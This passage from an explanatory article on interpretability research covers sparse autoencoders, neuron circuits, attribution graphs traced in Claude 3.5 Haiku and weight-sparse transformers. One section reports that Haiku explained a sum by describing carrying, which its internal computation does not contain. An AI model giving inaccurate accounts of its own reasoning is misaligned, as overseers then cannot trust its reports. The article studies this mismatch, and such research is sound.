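x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Here g is a simple nonlinear function, typically one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. The b terms are constants learned in training. In the original design, training minimises

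loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which pushes the autoencoder to keep the information in x. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes it to use few features at a time. The researcher chooses λ, the weight of the penalty.

In 2023 Anthropic applied the method to a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and extracted thousands of features. Many were far easier to describe than the neurons, including one that responded to text about God. In 2024 Olah wrote on Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important open problem, but that there had since been very significant progress on it.

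The same year, Anthropic found millions of features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) reports that amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model mention the bridge even where it was irrelevant. The feature therefore affected the output and was not merely correlated with the topic. Anthropic acknowledged that mapping what a model represents does not explain all of its computations.

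### Where the autoencoders fell short

The loss formula causes some of the method's faults. For a single feature of true strength a, with a direction of length 1, the loss is smallest when the autoencoder records a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, it records a feature of strength 1 as 0.9 and drops a feature of strength 0.08. Some of the original vector is therefore always missing from the reconstruction. Researchers who build circuits from autoencoder features usually include the missing part as an "error term", which affects the output but can't be interpreted.

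The penalty can also distort the features. Suppose one feature means "starts with S" and another means "snake". On the word "snake" both should be active, and two features of strength 1 add 2 to the sum in the penalty. If their directions are perpendicular, a single feature pointing along their sum would add only 1.41. The autoencoder can therefore lower the penalty by building the "S" information into the "snake" feature and leaving the general feature inactive. This is called absorption, and it means that the "starts with S" feature fails to activate on some words that start with S, despite its label.

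In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. For example, a single feature for mathematics might become separate features for algebra and geometry. No dictionary size is obviously right, so dictionary learning does not produce a definitive list of the network's features.

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting weights can also learn different dictionaries. A later Astral Codex Ten post, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and that features that had seemed crisp turned out vague. The supposed God feature might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. A good summary score is not enough to show that the network learned the features, because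 such scores often fail to distinguish learned features from those an autoencoder can extract from a network with random weights.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoder features were useful in practice for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were absent from the training data. Classifiers built on the features did worse than linear probes trained directly on the activations, particularly on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. In March 2025 the team announced that it would give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders less priority but would keep using them as one tool among others.

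*Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a Stanford website, cites a similar result from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, where autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines. These comparisons favour methods that target a concept chosen in advance. A probe for harmful intent needs labelled examples of it, whereas an autoencoder might reveal a feature that nobody thought to look for. But if an autoencoder misses information that a simple probe finds easily, its features are hard to trust as an inventory of what the network represents.

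### Circuits made of neurons

The case for autoencoders had also rested on a comparison that was unfair to neurons. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier circuit research had compared autoencoder features with the outputs of an MLP block rather than with its neurons, which are the values between the block's two matrix multiplications.

The difference matters because the block's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. A function that sets negative numbers to zero, for example, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). In axes rotated by 45°, the same vector is (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged. The computation therefore depends on the individual neurons in a way that it does not depend on the coordinates of the block's output.

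Arora and colleagues compared the possible units on the four sentence patterns of their subject–verb agreement test.

| Beginning of the sentence | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

For each kind of unit, they built circuits of many sizes from the highest-ranked units, then measured each circuit's faithfulness and how much of the behaviour survived without it. A kind of unit is better for this purpose if a smaller circuit is faithful and little of the behaviour survives without it.

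Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP blocks' outputs. With the standard ranking method, integrated gradients, they were somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Relevance patching closed this gap, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores. The comparison somewhat favoured the autoencoders, because their circuits could include the uninterpretable error term whenever it ranked high enough. Neurons need no error term because they are part of the network.

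The researchers repeated the test without matched sentence pairs, which differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, because such pairs are hard to write for most interesting behaviours. Circuits built from neurons were again smaller than those built from the other units. Further tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

These results show that few neurons matter for a given behaviour, but not that a person can say what each of those neurons means. Arora and colleagues provide some evidence on this in a case study, where they asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic had studied a similar question in one of its own models using a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder.

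The search found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer. The researchers used a language model's descriptions of the neurons to pick out 23 and sort them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states.

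By setting the activation of one "say a capital" neuron somewhere between zero and twice its normal value, the researchers could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions. This is strong evidence that some single neurons have a meaningful role. But the 23 neurons were chosen because their descriptions made sense, and the other 234 also affected the answer. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

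### Reading the cat-and-car neuron again

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. He re-examined the neuron he helped make famous and concluded that it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it.

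The extra examples matter because almost any list of things has something in common. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates its reasoning with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, all of which Italy produces. That reading is ingenious, but it would be credible only if the neuron also responded to Italian products not on the list. The V-shape reading has better support, since it covers pool tables and trains as well as the original cats and cars. The cat legs in the 2020 description fit it less obviously.

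Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If he is right, the neurons that seemed to mix dogs and cars may be detecting that shared pose, rather than combining a car feature with a dog detector.

He calls the main cause of apparent mixing "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron first learns one pattern, then extends to related ones, and then to patterns related to those. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think them unrelated. Superposition, by contrast, would combine patterns in one neuron because they rarely occur together, regardless of their meaning.

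He argues that other apparent mixtures come from poor tools. One example, in a passage of the essay that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, is a neuron in a frontier language model that responded to "pr", to web addresses in an encoded format and to some Bengali text. Decoding the addresses revealed "pr" words, and the Bengali text also fitted the pattern once translated.

The essay claims that networks rely on superposition so little that researchers can ignore it when they study neurons, though it does not deny that superposition could occur. A neuron sends the same signal onwards whatever activated it, which suggests a test of this claim. If a neuron that responds to cats and cars is a shape detector, later layers should use its signal similarly for both. If it combines two unrelated features, later layers should have to cancel one whenever only the other is present.

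### Why 1.7% and 90% measure different things

The figure that drew the most attention comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. In many current models, a neuron's activation can be negative or positive, and the two ends may respond to different things. Counting poles is reasonable because later layers can distinguish the two ends by the sign of the activation. But a neuron that responds to legal text at one end and recipes at the other counts as two clean poles, although it has two unrelated meanings. If 90% of poles are clean and the two ends are independent, both ends are clean in 81% of neurons.

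Press reports compare the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a more useful comparison, because Cammarata has also re-examined GPT-2 XL, the model from that project.

| Year | Model | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons | Interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
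| 2026 | GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | about 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B, neuron poles | One main job, related offshoots allowed | about 90% |

The weights of GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a looser standard or both. Sampling error could account for only about four percentage points either way. In 2023 GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and the project scored the explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. A low score could mean the neuron had no simple meaning or GPT-4 had described it badly. The newer figures depend instead on a judgement about whether a neuron's uses belong together.

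The remaining rise from 70% to 90% could reflect a better model. Cammarata says larger models learn narrower neurons, such as one for the feeling of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. But the unit also changed from neurons to poles. Mowshowitz rejects the comparison between 1.7% and 90% for similar reasons, but considers the work a real advance.

All the 2026 figures are provisional. Cammarata calls his thesis a working hypothesis, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He has promised a technical companion paper on the language-model experiments that will also cover Kimi K3 and other models with up to trillions of weights. The essay had not been peer reviewed, and Head Topics notes that the percentages depend on the thresholds chosen. Until other researchers can apply the same criteria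 to the same neurons, the 90% is best treated as one team's estimate.

### How loosely can "one job" be defined?

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and that several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him.

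Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The essay argues that we should treat a neuron with two or three meanings as having a few grouped meanings, because they are similar from the network's point of view. It also suggests thinking of neurons less as nouns and more as gates that control what passes through the network. On this view, responding to "iy" and to "do it yourself" can be part of one job. But someone trying to predict when the neuron will be active needs to know about both, and the label "iy" would be wrong about the second.

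Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, the new version makes clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This claim is more modest than saying it was never a cat-and-car neuron, but it does not answer the objection about the standard. A better answer would be to write a description of each neuron, use it to predict the neuron's activity on new text, and report how often the predictions fail.

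According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but find it hard to guarantee that they have the whole picture. If 2% of the neurons in a million-neuron model are unexplained, that is 20,000 neurons. This matters most to anyone trying to rule out a dangerous behaviour, because the behaviour could come from the unexplained neurons or from weak secondary functions that an audit of neurons' main functions would miss.

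### From readable neurons to behaviour

Even labelling every neuron perfectly would not explain what the network does with them. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when active alongside a neuron for socks, and the two correct labels would not reveal the plan. According to Head Topics, he also argues that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect into circuits.

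The modular addition networks are a small example of this. Most of their neurons respond mainly to one frequency, which makes them easy to describe individually. But the clock and pizza algorithms both use such neurons, so researchers could not tell the two apart from a list of frequencies. They had to find out how the network combined the waves from the two numbers.

Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He argues that understanding a whole network may even be easier than looking for a vague concept such as deception among unexplained neurons. He also suggests that reading the network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs, but he calls this idea highly speculative.

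A neuron audit also leaves out other parts of the network, such as attention heads. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects no single tool to be enough. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLP blocks as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects researchers to need different methods for attention and for the residual stream.

Arora and colleagues also measured connections between neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons for verb agreement, they estimated how strongly each one influenced the others and removed the weakest connections. They needed about 100,000 connections to keep faithfulness above 80%. Nobody could read that many one by one, and they cover only the choice between singular and plural verb forms in four kinds of sentence.

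## Tracing single answers in Claude

Explaining one answer to one prompt takes a smaller diagram than explaining verb agreement across many sentences, because most of a network's features are inactive on any given text. Two papers that Anthropic published together in March 2025 trace single answers in this way. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, mostly using an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

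### A readable substitute for the MLP blocks

The features of a sparse autoencoder describe what a network represents at one point but not how the network computed that representation. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it can replace the block. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses only a few features at a time.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of the MLP block in that layer and in every later one:

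a(ℓ) = g(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists the activations of the features that read from it, and g sets values below a threshold to zero. ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of the MLP block, and W(k→ℓ) holds what the features of layer k write to layer ℓ. Training reduces the prediction error across all layers and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active per token.

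Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers, which shortens the chains a person has to read. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step path of Copenhagen features passing on the same information. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the merged version doesn't show. If this reinforcement also happens across Claude's own layers, the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate.

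### From one prompt to a graph

A model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks is only a rough copy of the original, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, store its attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and the factors by which it rescales its vectors, and hold these fixed in the copy. Then, at every layer and token, they add an error term, which is the real output of the MLP block minus the transcoder's prediction. The error terms guarantee that the corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original, so this match is not evidence that the features are right.

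With attention fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph:

contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight combines every direct route from s to t, through the residual stream or through the fixed attention heads. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 1.5. A "say a capital" feature has an activation of 1 and a weight of 2 to the same target, and the error terms contribute 0.5. The "say Austin" feature then receives 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5. In the graph, 3 of this is attributed to the "Texas" feature.

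The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and its edges are these contributions. Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph by estimating each node's influence on the output along all paths. They take the size of every edge, ignoring its sign, and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these values, A² contains the paths of two steps and A³ those of three, so

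total influence = A + A² + A³ + …

By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which removes roughly 90% of the nodes. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.

Researchers do the remaining work by hand, labelling each feature by reading texts that activate it and merging features that play the same role on the prompt into "supernodes". For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three of the active features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but the researchers treat them as one because all that matters here is that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues also tried grouping features automatically, but no method they found could produce all the groups they needed.

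A finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in that model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. Part of this test is circular, because the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the transcoder's own weights, and an experiment that holds attention fixed is nearly bound to confirm it. The effects further along the chain are more informative, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the output, so the researchers had to push them to the negative of their normal activation or beyond. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

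### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

The graph contains two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and the two paths meet at "say Austin". The other connects "Dallas" directly to "Austin".

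Lindsey and colleagues first suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals.

They then ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland and found a set of "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones in their place, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the intermediate step. Suppressing the Texas features could have made the model name some other capital for many reasons, but only the two-step account predicts which capital should follow from the swap. Replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state also worked in some cases, but required a stronger intervention.

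Arora and colleagues found a similar structure in Llama using single neurons, so the finding does not seem to depend on the transcoder. Neither result shows how much of the answer comes from the two-step route rather than the shortcut.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=" correctly with 95. The graph splits the work between two main paths that run in parallel:

- An approximate path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and concludes that the sum is near 92.
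- A last-digit path combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and concludes that the sum ends in 5.

Only one number within five of 92 ends in 5, so together the two paths give 95.

The last-digit path depends on what the researchers call lookup-table features, each of which responds to one combination, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". At first sight these seem unnecessary, since a feature could respond to the sum directly. But a feature responds to a sum of its inputs, so its input for the pair (x, y) has the form p(x) + q(y). This means that

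input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four terms. A feature that is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where the sum is not 5. Detecting a sum takes an intermediate step, and the lookup-table features provide it.

When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path collapsed and the approximate path stayed mostly intact. The model then output 98 with high confidence, as if it had kept the approximate size of the sum and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model produced 91. The results are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but the exact outputs are less predictable than the first result suggests.

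The same lookup-table feature is active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year of publication. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Finding the feature at work in a different kind of text is better evidence of a general mechanism than testing more sums in the same format would be.

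Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before. The part of the reply about the ones is roughly right, since one path does combine 6 and 9, but the graph contains no carrying, and the tens digit comes from the approximate path. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which a model learns to explain sums by imitating written explanations, separately from learning to do them.

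An attribution graph can expose such a mismatch, but it does not show which internal states a model can report. Gurnee and colleagues study this question in a July 2026 paper on a shared space of verbalizable representations, which are those a model can put into words.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and asked it to complete a rhyming couplet. Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because a language model produces one token at a time, the researchers expected Haiku to choose a word that rhymed and made sense only when it reached the end of the line.

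The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active there before the model began the second line. They received input from features for the sound of "it" and promoted the final word.

The researchers made several changes to these features:

- Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break led the model to write a different line that ended in "habit".
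- Suppressing both words and activating a feature for "green" made the model more likely to end with "green", but only when they did this at the line break. The same change at any other token had no effect.
- Activating "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems made the line end in that word in 70% of cases.

In the last experiment, the model's line often failed to rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model normally wrote a line ending in "night", but with the "green" feature active it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the printed examples for the "rabbit" feature ends in "hare", so that feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

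The researchers traced the word "like" in the middle of the line to check whether the model used the rhyme when writing the words before it. The "rabbit" features contributed to "like" by promoting features for comparisons, and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording to suit "habit". The researchers call this planning, in the sense that a representation of a later word influences the words that lead up to it.

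"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports finding features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. Either the model does not always plan, or the transcoder has no feature for some of the words, and the method cannot show which.

### How much the graphs leave out

Both papers are open about how much they leave unexplained.

| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
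| Prompts on which the 18-layer model and its uncorrected copy agree on the most likely next token | about 50% |
| Influence on the output that starts at error terms, in one example graph for the 18-layer model | 39% |
| Prompts that gave satisfying insight, mostly with Haiku | about a quarter |

The first figure comes from a fairly hard test, since Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. But it may overstate how well the method works on Claude, because the largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

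The 39% figure was measured on a sentence about telephone interviews. The other 61% of the influence can be traced back to the words of the prompt, compared with only 37% when each layer has a separate transcoder. Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so any path that reaches one stops there. When the model refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

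Lindsey and colleagues say the figure of a quarter is hard to quantify, and it rests on their own judgement of what counts as insight. They also say that the published cases are successes and that each covers a small part of what the model was doing. The Dallas, addition and rhyme findings show that these mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not how common they are.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves a different kind of gap, because the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to the token it came from. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, an induction head supplies "Sally". The attribution graph for Haiku shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, not how the head found it. Earlier circuit research had already explained this case, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards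 here.

The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature on the tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right answer.

A path in the graph may not closely match what the original model does. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a fairly good rank correlation, 0.72, with the measured effect of removing the first feature. But when the researchers disturbed the original model and the corrected copy in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later and then diverged substantially over the following layers. Long chains in a graph are therefore less reliable than short ones.

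### Why one graph is not yet an algorithm

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published a review, the *Circuits Research Landscape*. In it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare attribution graphs to execution traces, which are logs of what a program did on one run. A log of a program adding 57 and 39 lists the steps for those two numbers, but a reader can't tell from it what the program would do with other numbers, or which instructions it skipped.

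An attribution graph is limited to a single prompt because its edges depend on that prompt's activations and attention patterns. It also leaves out inactive features, which can matter. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for famous names suppress them. This suppression helps explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, but it appears in the graph only if a researcher already suspects it and adds the inactive features by hand.

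Combining graphs is hard because similar prompts use different features. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and described essentially the same circuit each time. Of the 27 features in the parts that the languages shared, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Readers can recognise the same circuit in different graphs mainly because a person has sorted the features into groups.

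The researchers came closest to a general description with addition. They could run all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and record when each feature was active. They could also compare what one feature writes to the residual stream with what another reads from it, which gives a connection strength that does not depend on the prompt. For most features these strengths are misleading, because two features that are never active together can still have a strong connection. But most connections among the features that respond to addition problems made sense. For instance, features for "say a number ending in 5" received input from both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". The connection strengths still omit any influence that travels through attention.

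Even for addition, the choice of units affects what the algorithm looks like. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models add with a version of the clock, using waves much as the modular addition networks do. The graphs show lookup tables instead. The two accounts may describe the same computation, since a collection of narrow features can cover a curve piece by piece. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in this way, because their training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape.

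Labels are a further source of error. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled the addition features from ordinary texts alone, they made numerous mistakes, such as mistaking the "6 + 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature. They found these mistakes because they could check every possible sum, an exhaustive check that isn't possible for a feature labelled "harmful request".

### Open models, attention and automatic labels

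Outside researchers could not check the Claude results, because Anthropic does not release the model's weights. Anthropic partly addressed this in May 2025 with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, which announced a software library for open models and a web interface on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring features. By August, users had made more than 7,000 graphs there.

The replications in the *Circuits Research Landscape* support the general method. In Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, a similar prompt about Dallas again activated "Texas" and then "say Austin", alongside shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Some features were active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and suppressed smaller numbers. Another feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with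 this task. An earlier study of GPT-2 had described the mechanism somewhat differently, and the Goodfire team attributed some of the difference to how narrow transcoder features are.

The joint review also tested whether a more accurate copy of a model gives a better graph. Further training brought a GPT-2 copy's output closer to the original's, reducing a standard measure of the difference from 0.33 to 0.20. But the share of influence that could be traced back to the prompt fell slightly, from 72.3% to 70.5%. Error terms therefore remain a problem on open models, and matching the original's output more closely does not necessarily reduce them.

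Researchers have made more progress on attention. An attention head's query and key are both sums of features, so the attention score splits into contributions from pairs of features. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important pair would be "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". The difficulty is the number of pairs, since 100 active features on each side give 10,000. In August 2025 the joint review noted that a method for including attention existed but nobody had reproduced it on open models. Neuronpedia now hosts a tool from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that traces these query–key interactions and uses LORSA, a trained substitute for the attention layers. This addresses the most serious gap in the original graphs, though a second substitute may add its own errors.

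Other researchers have tried to automate the labelling and grouping of features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a language model pick out the main concepts in a prompt and write four or five variants with the same structure but different content. The variants can show whether a feature responds to Dallas in particular or to any city in that position. They also slightly reduce the reliance on a single prompt.

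*ADAG* (2026) groups the parts of a graph by their attribution profiles, which record the inputs that influenced them and the outputs they affected. A language model then describes each group. In a test on a set of questions about state capitals, the procedure sorted the parts into 64 groups. *ADAG* scores each description by how well a simulator can use it to predict the group's attributions, and scores descriptions written by people the same way. This reduces the reliance on personal judgement, because a description that merely sounds right should score badly. However, the score cannot detect a mechanism missing from the graph.

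## Networks trained to be easy to reverse-engineer

Attribution graphs replace layers that are hard to read with a readable substitute, which always misses part of what those layers do. The alternative is to train a network whose own parts are readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They forced nearly all the weights of small language models to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections.

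### Forcing weights to zero

In an ordinary ("dense") network, a neuron that reads from a residual stream of 2,048 numbers has 2,048 incoming weights. In the sparsest of the OpenAI models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has just a handful of connections. Researchers hope this is too few for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

Training works as usual, except that after every weight update the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks gradually during the first half of training. The models also set three quarters of their activations to zero at each step of the computation. The training data was Python code generated by other OpenAI models.

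Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on/off switch. A node is one neuron, or one of the numbers that a head or MLP block reads, writes or uses internally. They kept the weights fixed and trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes on as possible. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training text. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

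The result covers all prompts of the task, whereas an attribution graph covers one.

### Closing a quotation

Python accepts both single and double quotation marks, but a string has to end with the kind it began with. The circuit for choosing the matching closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark (the detector). Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one (the type).
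2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the last token is always the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

A positive value there raises the score of the closing double quote, and a negative value raises the score of the closing single quote. The table shows the calculation for `print("hello world`, using invented activations and a query of 1.

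| Token | Detector (key) | Type (value) | Attention from the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| `("` | 6 | +1 | 99.3% |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| `world` | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |

The head outputs 0.99. With a single mark, the type would be −1 and the output −0.99.

The two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit by following connections, without having the task in mind. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

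A second circuit decides whether to close one list or two. One head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens give the same average as one in 20, so the model should close too few brackets when a nested list is long. It should also close too many when a comment before the list contains stray opening brackets. The full network made both mistakes. This supports the explanation more than a faithfulness score would, because the researchers predicted the errors from the circuit and then found them in the full network.

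The team interpreted three circuits by hand, including these two, and spent about one researcher-day on each. It chose them because they looked simple. The team could only partly interpret the computation in the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

### Sixteen times smaller, at a price

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were on average roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's. Removing these circuits from the full sparse model badly damaged its performance on the tasks, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

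The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights leave those blocks almost empty. The team thinks better software could make sparse models more efficient, but never as efficient as dense ones, so it does not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

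Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. However, Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability, and training on more text generally made the circuits larger. In a comment on Leo Gao's forum post about the paper (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to things such as a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and a couple of attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

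The follow-up paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of whole circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

### When pruning invents a circuit

A small circuit is useful only if the network works that way. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on short stories and mostly reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, but only some did on a third. Drori also found several signs that the search for switches can produce a circuit the network does not use.

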